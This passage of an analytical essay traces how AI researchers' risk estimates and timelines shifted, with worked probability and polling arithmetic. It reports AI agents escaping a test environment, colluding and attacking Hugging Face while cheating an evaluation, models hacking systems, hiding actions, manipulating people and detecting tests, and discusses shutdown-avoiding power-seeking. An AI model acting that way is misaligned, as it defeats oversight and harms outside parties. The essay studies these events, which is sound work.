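He also admits that a bad mood over his pet rabbit's illness contributed to an even gloomier post a few days earlier. Researchers rarely mention such things, but mood presumably affects what they say too, so a change of tone between two interviews may not reflect a change in belief.

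### From hastening superintelligence to expecting failure

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind twice, and neither change began with an impressive new AI model. As a teenager in the 1990s, he wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to speed it up. In a series of essays in 2008, he explained that he had assumed a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what is truly right and then do it, so there was no need to choose its goals.

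His doubts started when he asked himself what would happen if there were no objective morality for the machine to discover. At first he treated this as an unlikely case that deserved a backup plan. When he tried to write the plan, he found that he had to specify what goals the machine should have, and he had no idea how. He later came to see intelligence as a process that steers the world towards whatever outcomes it ranks highly, which need not be kind ones. Once he accepted this, he concluded that his earlier project could have killed everyone if it had succeeded.

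That was a change in conditional risk, from close to zero to very high, and it came from argument alone. For years afterwards he worked on alignment as a problem that a small group might solve. The second change became public in April 2022, when he wrote that humanity was not going to solve it and should aim to fail with dignity. That June he published a long list of reasons. Many of them were old, but after years of work he now saw no approach that he expected to succeed, and AI capabilities were advancing quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 2023) put his estimate of the risk above 90%.

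The lack of a solution to alignment is evidence, but its strength depends on how much people had worked on the problem. Very few people worked on it before 2020, and most of them shared the same few ideas. Failure by thousands of people over twenty years would be much more alarming.

Yudkowsky also spent years debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it took over the world in a weekend. Hanson thought this very unlikely because innovation has mostly been gradual and spread across many industries. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he complains that many people have told him they no longer worry much about this scenario but have found new worries that are just as serious. That can be reasonable if they had the new worries all along. But if someone gives up the main reason for a belief and their confidence doesn't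 fall at all, their belief probably didn't depend much on that reason.

### Christiano's numbers, 2023 to 2026

Paul Christiano is the easiest to study because he has given figures for several years. His picture of the danger was once much less dramatic than Yudkowsky's. In a passage quoted by Hanson, he expected AI to pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while people slowly lost their influence over where society was going. He wrote that a sudden collapse might come only at the end, and that the catastrophe probably wouldn't look like a malicious system taking its creators by surprise.

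In April 2023, Paul Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover. He said the figure would have been about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one, though he called that condition ambiguous. In October 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, that there was a 15% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040 of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that would capture vastly more energy than the Earth receives. He added that these numbers were several months old and that 60% by 2040 might be closer.

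In September 2026, Christiano warned of losing control of AI in the very near term. He cited the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment, in a statement reproduced in Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In a series of lectures that November, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he went further and called the risk of a takeover within three years high.

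| | 2023 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover if developers take no precautions | About 50% | – | "Something like a coin flip" |
| Takeover or loss of control, all things considered | 22% at any time | 4% within one year, 15% within three | "Exceptionally high" |
| Arrival of extremely capable AI | 15% by 2030 | Full automation of AI research in several months to several years | One in three within a year if nobody slows down |

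The first row hardly changes. The conditions differ slightly, since in 2023 he imagined no effort to prevent a takeover and in 2026 he imagined building AI in the fastest and easiest way. But they are close enough that the small change suggests he hasn't become much more pessimistic about what happens when developers are careless.

His timeline could account for nearly all of the change. By his 2023 numbers, the chance of a takeover by about 2030 was roughly:

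0.15 × 0.22 = 3.3%

In September 2026 he gave 15% for the three years to September 2029, which is more than four times as much. Suppose that his conditional risk had stayed at 22%. To reach 15%, he would then need to think that sufficiently powerful AI had this chance of arriving within three years:

0.15 / 0.22 = 68%

That fits what he said in November, when he gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a single year. The calculation is rough, because AI might be able to take over well before it could build a Dyson sphere. His conditional risk has probably risen somewhat too, because he thinks a sudden acceleration would make alignment harder, and he must have expected more progress on alignment, since he lists its "continued difficulty" as a reason for concern.

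An increase from 15% to 68% isn't a sign of inconsistency either. Someone who starts at 15% has at most a 22% chance of ever reaching 68%, so a consistent person could expect a surprise like this now and then.

Christiano is generally happy with his old predictions but says he misjudged speed. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him as saying that things moved "way faster than I anticipated", and comments that, apart from the timing, his picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016.

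### Evidence he had asked for in advance

In the 2023 interview, Patel asked Christiano what would change his timeline. Christiano said he would adjust it each time he saw what a model could do with ten times more training. He also wanted to see AI doing real jobs, because there was then hardly any evidence that it could do very useful mental work, and so no trend to extend. He warned that such a trend might become clear only a year or two before "the end of days".

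In November 2026 he named two large updates from the previous two months, both of this kind. One came from AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science. He said that AI had advanced mathematics more in October than in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he called this "an extremely alarming warning shot" for many people. He worries that the same could happen in machine learning, which resembles mathematics but involves messier problems and needs more computing power. The other came from reports by Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the past six to twelve months.

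He also cites a Center for AI Safety test based on freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. According to Infobae, AI systems completed less than 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now complete around 40%. In two months, his probability that progress will keep accelerating rose from 50% to about two-thirds. This roughly doubled the odds, as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would. He stressed that the data deserved little confidence.

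Other researchers can't fully check this evidence. Three people from METR spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a similar conclusion, but they couldn't publish the results. How much readers should update on that conclusion therefore depends mostly on how much they trust METR.

Christiano's statement in November that the risk over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" may not be a change from September's 4%. It sounds worse, but 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4% and 4% is four times 1%.

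### Becoming less worried

Shifts toward less worry about AI risk get less attention, but a few researchers have documented them or given reasons for one. In November 2023, the machine-learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published an essay arguing that AI is easy to control. They put the risk of a catastrophic takeover at about 1%.

Belrose and Pope base much of their case on how language models behave. Older arguments for worrying about AI often imagined a machine that follows instructions literally, with disastrous results, but language models turned out to be good at working out what people mean, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing. Belrose and Pope also point out that developers can inspect and adjust every connection in a network, and can reward or penalise anything it does in training. No parent or employer has that much control over a person, yet most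 people grow up with fairly normal values. The two expect a model to learn ordinary human values long before it can plot against anyone, because those values appear throughout its training data.

This is a serious argument about conditional risk, and someone can accept it and still expect superhuman AI within a few years. But it fits the models of 2023 better than those of 2026. The 2023 models learned mostly by imitating text, while developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Christiano argues in his lectures that this produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. If he is right, control over training is less useful than Belrose and Pope expected, because developers can penalise only what they notice.

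The alignment researcher Alex Turner is a clearer case of a changed mind, because he published his earlier view. For his doctorate, he proved theorems about when an artificial agent's best possible strategy involves gaining power, such as by avoiding shutdown. In a paper presented in 2021, he and his colleagues showed that the best strategy does involve gaining power for most goals in a wide range of simple environments. Many people took this as mathematical support for worry about AI.

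The theorems are still correct, but Turner later decided that they have much less bearing on real AI systems than he had thought. They describe an agent that perfectly maximises its reward. In a 2022 essay he argued that training doesn't normally create such an agent, because rewards strengthen whatever behaviour came before them, and a network may never come to have reward as a goal at all. In 2024 he wrote that many of the standard arguments for existential risk from AI are wrong, including some that he had once found persuasive. He remained concerned about other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power.

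### Two researchers who hardly moved

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has watched the same progress they have. In January 2022 he said on a podcast that language models would never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He said this is too obvious for anyone to write down, so even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text wouldn't know it. Within about a year, language models were answering questions about this correctly.

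LeCun sees such answers as evidence of how far text can substitute for understanding, rather than of understanding itself. He still expects human-level AI to need a different approach, but his timeline has shortened. In 2023 he was talking about decades, and by late 2024 he was saying it might take several years to a decade.

LeCun's update on capabilities had no visible effect on his p(doom). It shouldn't have, since his estimate is low because he thinks advanced AI would pose little risk if built, not because he thinks it is far off. A researcher can therefore update on capabilities and still seem not to have changed his mind. Only evidence about how advanced AI behaves could change LeCun's estimate, and he thinks the systems that alarm other people are the wrong kind to provide it.

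In a 2019 New York Times essay, Melanie Mitchell argued that it makes little sense to imagine a machine with superhuman intelligence that lacks the common sense to see that its goal is harmful. She thinks intelligence can't be neatly separated from goals and values because they develop together. In a 2021 paper, she added that AI researchers have repeatedly mistaken success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. By 2023 she was willing to consider that language models might have a kind of understanding unlike our own, which is a change in her view of AI but not of the risk of catastrophe.

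Mitchell learned her approach from Hofstadter. In the 1980s, they developed a program that solves analogy puzzles with strings of letters, such as "If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to?" But they responded differently to the new models. Hofstadter was shaken by how fluent they were. In 2024, Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis gave GPT models puzzles of this type with the alphabet in a scrambled order. People did fairly well, but the models did much worse than on the normal alphabet. Mitchell took this as evidence that the models had partly relied on familiar patterns.

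The result shows that two people with the same training can disagree about what counts as evidence. One judges a model by how impressive its performance is, the other by whether that performance survives a small change to the task. Someone who always uses the second test will change their mind later, but will sometimes avoid a false alarm. The result doesn't establish the limits of today's AI, because developers have since replaced those models with far better ones.

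### What moved and what moved it

| Person | Timeline | Conditional risk | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2015–2023 | Much shorter | Little sign of change | Digital models may learn better than brains |
| Bengio, 2016–2026 | Much shorter | Higher | ChatGPT, then the events of 2026 |
| Hofstadter, 2022–2023 | Much shorter | Unclear | A series of AI successes up to GPT-4 |
| Smith, 2023–2026 | Unclear | Higher | AI that writes and runs software |
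| Yudkowsky, 2000–2008 | Little sign of change | Very much higher | Intelligence doesn't imply good goals |
| Yudkowsky, 2008–2022 | Shorter | Higher | No promising solution to alignment |
| Christiano, 2023–2026 | Much shorter | Perhaps somewhat higher | AI's research ability and faster progress |
| Turner, 2021–2024 | Unclear | Lower | His theorems don't describe trained networks |
| LeCun, 2022–2024 | Shorter | No sign of change | – |
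| Mitchell, 2019–2024 | Little sign of change | No sign of change | – |

Nobody in the table reports a longer timeline, as we should expect if AI progress surprised most people in the same direction. Seeing new capabilities mostly shortened timelines, and it often affected people who had known the arguments for years. Bengio and Hofstadter fit Carlsmith's description of someone who accepts a possibility in theory but feels it is real only when there is something concrete to look at.

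Changes in conditional risk were less uniform. Yudkowsky's first change and Turner's were in opposite directions, but each happened because he found a fault in his own reasoning. Both had worked on the question full-time, which may be why an argument could move them so far. An hour-long talk is too short for most people to discover that something they have relied on for years is wrong. Bengio's conditional risk changed instead because he saw, in the events of 2026, how AI systems behaved when their developers lost track of them.

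### Hindsight and missing conversions

Earlier records support most of these accounts. Hinton's 2015 forecast matches his memory of it, and Christiano said in 2023 what sort of evidence would change his mind. The records fit Hofstadter's account less well if it is read as a sudden change, because he was already terrified in 2014. People often make a gradual change sound abrupt when they describe it, since one clear trigger is easier to remember than many small ones.

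Second-hand records can mislead too. On March 13, 2023, Astral Codex Ten listed Christiano at 10–20%. Six weeks later he published a figure of 46%, but that figure also covered outcomes other than an AI takeover. A historian with only these two records might wrongly conclude that he had become three times as worried, and look for a cause.

It is harder to correct for the researchers who never give an account. Researchers who become frightened have more reason to speak than those who stop being frightened, because a warning might help. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, Huamani (2026) reported his concerns for the Associated Press, but a colleague who became less worried and stayed would be unlikely to get similar coverage. Suppose 100 researchers become much more worried and 100 become much less worried. If 20 of the first group and two of the second write about it, readers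 will see ten conversions to worry for every one away from it, even though the groups are the same size.

Journalists report Hinton's views because he is famous, and other researchers then take those views into account. One person's change of mind can therefore appear several times in the record without adding independent evidence about AI. This may have happened when Christiano's lectures alarmed Hinton, who then took the message to politicians.

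The AI Impacts surveys give a rough idea of how typical the famous cases are. Hinton and Bengio shortened their timelines along with the rest of the field, but the field's median risk estimate changed much less. A large rise in estimated conditional risk, like Yudkowsky's, is probably rare among researchers.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are less affected by the selection problem because they were chosen for the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, years before any of them was known for changing his mind about AI risk. Two of the three have since become seriously worried. If we treated them as a random sample, the true share of comparable researchers who became worried could be anywhere from about 9% to 99%.

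## Model releases, incidents and public warnings, and what opinion did after them

Hinton, Bengio and Christiano can each name events that changed their views, but we can't tell from their accounts whether the same events changed anyone else's. To find out, a pollster would have to ask comparable researchers the same question shortly before and shortly after an event, with no other important event in between. The answers would also have to be anonymous, so that a new willingness to speak isn't mistaken for a change of belief.

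AI news events are rarely far enough apart for polls to measure the effect of just one. Between September 8 and 17, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that spread worldwide, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. In the same week as the resignation, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. OpenAI then announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its own models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). Polls taken before and after those ten days could measure only the combined effect of these events.

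Where there are no such polls, the next best evidence is when a researcher made a decision and when they first spoke about it. We can compare those dates with what they say had changed.

### ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the two open letters

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton left Google in early May, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI at the end of that month.

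These events all happened between the AI Impacts surveys of summer 2022 and October 2023, the closest thing to a before-and-after poll of researchers. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved more than a decade earlier, while the median risk estimates did not change. The new models are a more plausible cause of the earlier date than the letters, which contained no new information about what AI could do. If the letters had persuaded a large share of the field that catastrophe was much more likely, the median risk estimates should have risen.

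The medians could also have stayed flat because the same release frightened some researchers and reassured others, and the two effects cancelled out. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, three worried participants lowered their estimates because of the political and public reaction to GPT-4.

The pause letter and the statement on extinction asked signatories to endorse different things. The letter proposed a policy, and someone who puts the risk at 2% can support a pause because the safety procedures don't exist yet. Kommersant's *Politico* argues roughly this, saying that people can be unsure of the probability and still want the protocols first. Someone who puts the risk at 20% can refuse to sign because they think a pause would only help less careful companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hinton all signed the statement but not the letter, so counting only the letter's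 signatures would have missed three prominent people who considered the danger real.

Neither list records what the signatories had believed a year earlier. We know Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds because their earlier views are on record. For most of the others, a signature shows only that they were willing to speak publicly by spring 2023.

The public became more worried in the same period, and nearly all of the increase came within nine months of ChatGPT's release. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that the share rose "steadily" from 2021 to 52% by mid-2026, but it had already reached that level in August 2023.

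### When the sceptics seemed to be winning

Warnings continued in 2024, but they reached fewer people. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI that May and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts 6.1 million views of that post. Leike was criticizing his employer's priorities, which he could have done without changing his estimate of the risk.

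In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after months of extravagant promises, and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, the Trump administration's head of AI policy, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence had been "effectively proven wrong". Around the same time, investors began to worry about an AI bubble.

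Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes interviews for MIT Technology Review about whether any of this had changed the minds of 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. They included Hinton, Bengio, the textbook author Stuart Russell and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the previous year. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. But they still thought the danger was serious and the world unprepared.

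They gave two main reasons. Russell said that the case for worry "isn't about imminence", so a delay doesn't refute it. Toner said the recent change in timelines was much smaller than an earlier one. People in the field used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) in many decades, and most now expect it within a few years to 20 years. She would want a lot of people working on the problem even if AGI were 30 years away.

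This is consistent, because a two-year delay should hardly change a p(doom) that has no deadline. But the same reasoning applies to impressive capability gains. Someone who raised an undated estimate from 5% to 20% because GPT-4 was so impressive can't dismiss a disappointing GPT-5 just by saying that timing doesn't matter. They need some other reason not to lower the estimate partway.

GPT-5 was weak evidence of a slowdown. Its benchmark scores were the best at the time, and much of the disappointment came from bugs and from OpenAI briefly cutting off access to older models. Lengthening timelines slightly seems about the right response.

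The interviews can't show how many worried researchers became less worried in 2025. The interviewers sought out some of the best-known people in AI safety, and would have had less reason to include a researcher whom GPT-5 had reassured. The only large survey from these two years is the AI Impacts wave of December 2024, which came before GPT-5. Its median risk estimate rose to 10%. This is the only recorded rise in the field's median, and it came during a lull, though rounding makes it look larger than it was.

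### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The evaluation group METR and the research organisation Redwood Research later examined the agents' records. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack while trying to cheat on an evaluation, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026).

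This attack was evidence about conditional risk, because it showed how capable systems behave when their developers aren't in control of them, whereas a new benchmark record mostly affects people's timelines. People can still disagree about how strong that evidence is. The worried can point out that nobody told the agents to work together against an outside company. Sceptics can reply that, as the Los Angeles Times describes it, OpenAI was testing how far AI would go to solve a problem, and that we should expect it to go too far in such a test. OpenAI also promised better monitoring and temporarily paused training a powerful model. People who think companies fix problems as they appear can count that response in favour of their view.

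More than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter that July, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. According to Lichtenberg, the letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, and the signatories asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The Los Angeles Times describes the request more strongly, as a call for the government to coordinate a global slowdown. The timing suggests that the escape made people more willing to sign. But like the pause letter of 2023, this one recorded support for a policy and not how likely each signatory thought a bad outcome was, so we can't tell whether they had become more worried since June.

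Coxon also saw a reason for hope in the attack. In his resignation thread, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that "warning shots" like this one had made it more viable for US laboratories to agree on the pace of development. So the same incident can make someone more pessimistic about alignment and more optimistic about coordination. For example, a researcher who thinks catastrophe is possible only if companies race might respond to the attack by lowering her probability of a race from 90% to 70% but raising her estimate of the risk in a race from 30% to 35%. Her overall probability of catastrophe would then fall from 27% to 24.5%.

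Before: 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%

After: 0.7 × 0.35 = 24.5%

Her p(doom) has fallen slightly, although she now thinks that AI systems are more dangerous.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of its models seriously misbehaving from "very low" to "low", according to The Indian Express. This is one of the few cases from 2026 in which somebody answered much the same question twice. However, the company was judging its own models, which had become more capable in the meantime, so the rating could rise without any change in how Anthropic's researchers think about AI in general.

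Some safety researchers aren't much moved by examples of models misbehaving. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI risk, one of them said that when they looked into cases of apparent scheming, the models mostly seemed to be playing a science-fiction villain, or pursuing a sub-goal in a way that was arguably still aligned. Neither looked much like a competent system with an ambitious goal of its own. The interview was about cheating and scheming in general, so we can't tell from it what the researcher thought of 700 agents attacking a company.

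### September 2026: who left, and who spoke

On September 8, Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Within days the post had more than 100 million views, and several other researchers had made similar statements. The events happened in a different order from the chain reaction that news reports often described. NDTV, for example, wrote that Josh Engels had left Google DeepMind "days after" Coxon's warning.

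| Person | Left | Spoke publicly | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | July | Mid-September | AI could kill everyone, and time to prevent it may be running out |
| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | About August 22 | September 12 | He "now" sees a terrifying chance of immense harm within five years |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | Late August | September | People may not survive the race to build superhuman machines |
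| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 8 | September 8 | The companies are gambling with people's lives |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Stayed | Within a day of Coxon | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Stayed | September 12 | Development should slow down enough for safety work to keep up |

Chughtai, Engels and Benton had all left before Coxon posted anything, so his post can't have caused them to leave. But it may well have affected when they spoke and how many people listened.

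Coxon says his beliefs changed somewhat, but he had long been worried about AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* traces his concern to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he read at school. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. A former colleague there remembers him as a "normal researcher" who wasn't especially vocal about safety. A friend told him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and tried unsuccessfully to talk him out of working on it.

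Two of his expectations seem to have failed. Models improved at mathematics much faster than he had anticipated, which affects his timeline. He had also assumed that governments would coordinate to slow AI down if necessary, but in September he wrote that he didn't feel the world was on track to prevent a global race. This affects his conditional risk, since he no longer expects anyone to stop in time. He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models are becoming harder to monitor and now routinely recognise when someone is testing them. These problems, together with the pressure to race, were his breaking point.

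His resignation was also a way to speak out about a belief he already held. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he thinks he only said in public what AI researchers discuss in private. He hasn't given a probability, although The Indian Express attributes Hubinger's 10% estimate to him. He accepts the label "doomer" if it means someone who thinks people will die unless they change what they are doing. But eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits* points out that he doesn't think today's systems are an immediate threat to civilisation.

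By November he was less sure that resigning had been the right choice. At a Stanford event, he said he might have had more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he didn't rule out going back. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* notes that this isn't a change of mind about the risk. Researchers can leave a laboratory or return to one without becoming more or less worried.

Hubinger's statement is stronger evidence that he was being candid than that his views had changed. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone, but he didn't say that his estimate of the risk had risen. His colleague Samuel Marks added that senior employees tend to be more concerned than junior ones, in posts quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Both were describing existing opinion inside the company. The same article offers some sign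 that this opinion had been shifting. Its reporters had talked with dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI for months and thought they sounded "increasingly spooked". This is an impression from private conversations, but it comes from repeated contact with the same companies.

Chughtai does not say he changed his mind either. Reuters reporters Abraham and Kalia quote him as saying that he "earnestly" believes AI could kill us all. Coxon and Hubinger had both used the word "earnestly" a few days earlier. Chughtai had worked on safety and alignment at DeepMind, and he said this publicly about two months after leaving. Given that delay, the events of September are more likely to have changed his willingness to speak than his beliefs.

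Amodei changed his policy proposals in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among those companies and governments, and eventually wider international cooperation. He had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", and reports of the essay mention no new figure. He said the matter was urgent because AI is starting to help build its own successors. This could justify a new policy even if his p(doom) had not changed, because someone who thinks the dangerous period has arrived has more reason to act than someone who thinks it is several years away.

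Most people who had dismissed the danger continued to dismiss it. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real problems. No well-known sceptic appears to have publicly changed their mind because of Coxon's post.

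### Josh Engels's reasons

Engels is the most useful of these cases because he listed his reasons and reported a change. He worked on DeepMind's AGI safety team. MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, a profile from a research training programme, lists his subject as "alignment stress testing", which means looking for ways alignment methods fail. Before that he was a doctoral student of Max Tegmark, who argued for the worried side in the Munk Debate. So he was already concerned enough to make AI safety his job, and his case doesn't show what would persuade someone who dismisses the risk.

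In his September 12 post, quoted by NDTV, he wrote that he now sees a "terrifying chance" of AI doing immense harm within five years, and that he doesn't know the exact probability. The word "now" implies that he didn't think so before, or thought so less strongly. "Immense harm" is a broader category than extinction or permanent loss of control, so we can't infer his p(doom) from this sentence, or even place him in one of the three positions.

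His reasons affect different parts of the estimate. He says that AI companies are all trying to build superintelligence, and he expects AI systems to help build more capable successors, which will do the same in turn. That makes very capable AI more likely to arrive soon. He also says that researchers don't know how to make AI systems safe enough for this process, which concerns the conditional risk. Neither point was new in 2026, and a member of a safety team would have known both for years.

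Josh Engels cites the behaviour of recent models as new evidence, including systems that colluded with one another, hacked companies, hid what they were doing and tried to manipulate people. The Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks* reports that he said these incidents had strengthened his concerns because of what they indicated about the reliability of increasingly autonomous systems, not necessarily because each one was severe. He thinks models are becoming "less aligned over time, not more".

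This trend is central to his argument. Engineers expect faults in new technology, and isolated failures are compatible with steady improvement. But if alignment gets worse as models become more capable, the next, more powerful generation will be the least reliable so far, and it will help build the one after that.

A growing list of incidents doesn't quite establish such a trend. If companies run ten times as many agents as they did a year ago and serious incidents triple, the number of incidents per agent falls by 70%. Agents have also become much better at hacking, so incidents could rise even if models attempt harm no more often than before. A weaker model with the same goals might have tried to break into a company and failed without anyone noticing.

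Comparing how often successive models misbehave on the same tests, with the same opportunities to do so, would be more convincing, although a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Engels seems aware of this gap in the evidence. He wrote that the world needs to find out "how aligned current systems are", and he plans to investigate at METR where misalignment comes from and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

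He may have changed his mind because the incidents were worse than he had predicted, in which case he was right to raise his estimate. Or he may have expected something like them, as someone who stress-tests alignment for a living might, and changed his mind only because they made the danger feel real. Carlsmith would call that an update he should have made earlier. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what he predicted at the start of 2026.

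His decision to change jobs is better documented. He says he enjoyed his work at DeepMind, and he turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thought the stakes were so high. He decided this before Coxon's resignation made such statements international news, so he was unlikely to have been joining in. But his public post came four days after Coxon's, on the same day as Amodei's essay. His beliefs probably changed during the summer, and he had an audience for them in September.

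### What the public did

In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on September 20, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown and more oversight. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August.

This comparison meets the first two requirements, because the question was the same and both polls covered American adults. But the change is too small to distinguish from chance. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. The standard error of a proportion p in a simple random sample of n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives about 1.37 percentage points for September. If the August poll was the same size, its standard error was about 1.34 points. The standard error of the difference is then:

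√(1.37² + 1.34²) = 1.92 points

The 95% margin of error on the difference between the August and September polls is 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.8 points, which is larger than the 3-point rise. If opinion hadn't changed, two such polls would still differ by at least 3 points roughly one time in eight. The September poll's published margin of 3 points is slightly wider than the one calculated here, and using it for both polls would raise the margin on the difference to about 4.2 points. The August poll would have needed around 4,800 respondents for a 3-point difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

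The 39% was also the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March, but this is weak evidence that opinion changed. If the pollsters asked once a month and opinion never changed, the September reading would still be the highest about one time in seven by chance.

Even a clear rise wouldn't have shown that Coxon caused it. The poll opened after Amodei's essay and the responses to it, on September 17, the same day as the report on OpenAI's six new incidents. Americans were also turning against AI for other reasons. Lichtenberg cites trackers in which a majority came out against data centres in February and March 2026, months before the resignation. The Reuters/Ipsos question about "negative impact" also covers electricity bills and jobs as well as extinction.

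Two polls that did ask about the end of humanity have the opposite problem. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% said "somewhat" or "very" likely. In a poll for Politico from September 13 to 15, 2026, Public First found that 63% of 2,064 adults saw at least a moderate risk of this. SmarterArticles treats the second figure as proof that the events of September moved public opinion.

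A ten-point difference is far larger than sampling error, which would be about three points for polls of this size. But the two firms gave respondents different answers to choose from. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity could reasonably call that a "moderate risk" but would probably not call it "somewhat likely". In the Politico poll, 17% said destruction was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Counting only the first two groups gives 37%, and the polls would then appear to show a fall of 16 points since October.

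The polls also came from different firms with different samples, and they were 11 months apart. Even if YouGov had repeated its question in September 2026, any change would have reflected everything that happened in those months, including the attack on Hugging Face and the arguments about data centres. Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ* reports an AP-NORC poll from September 24 to 28, in which 64% of 2,140 adults said that AI was developing too fast. This single poll measured Americans' unease after Coxon's resignation, but not before it.

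The clearest change in September was an increase in attention. Coxon's post had over 115 million views when Axios interviewed him the day after he resigned. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February, had reached roughly a million views. Lichtenberg suggests that hostility to data centres had made the public more receptive. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, gives more weight to the attack on Hugging Face and to AI's recent breakthroughs in mathematics, which had convinced more people outside the industry that they should care.

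Lichtenberg also mentions a less flattering explanation, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. True claims can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right. A researcher who had read Sharma's post in February had little reason to find the same warning more convincing in September.

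### Which kinds of event move researchers

Capability gains have the best-documented effect. The large change in timelines in the AI Impacts surveys came as ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, and Coxon and Christiano both say that progress in mathematics surprised them. These events mostly changed researchers' timelines, since a model's ability to solve harder problems isn't direct evidence of what it would do with power.

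Observed misbehaviour is the more relevant kind of evidence for conditional risk. Engels and Bengio, who were already worried, both say that the incidents of 2026 made them more worried. Whether such incidents would change a sceptic's mind depends on what the sceptic expected, and participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study often thought that demonstrations of bad behaviour would prove little. The attack on Hugging Face was a real event with a victim, so one common objection to laboratory demonstrations doesn't apply to it, but nobody has measured how many researchers it persuaded.

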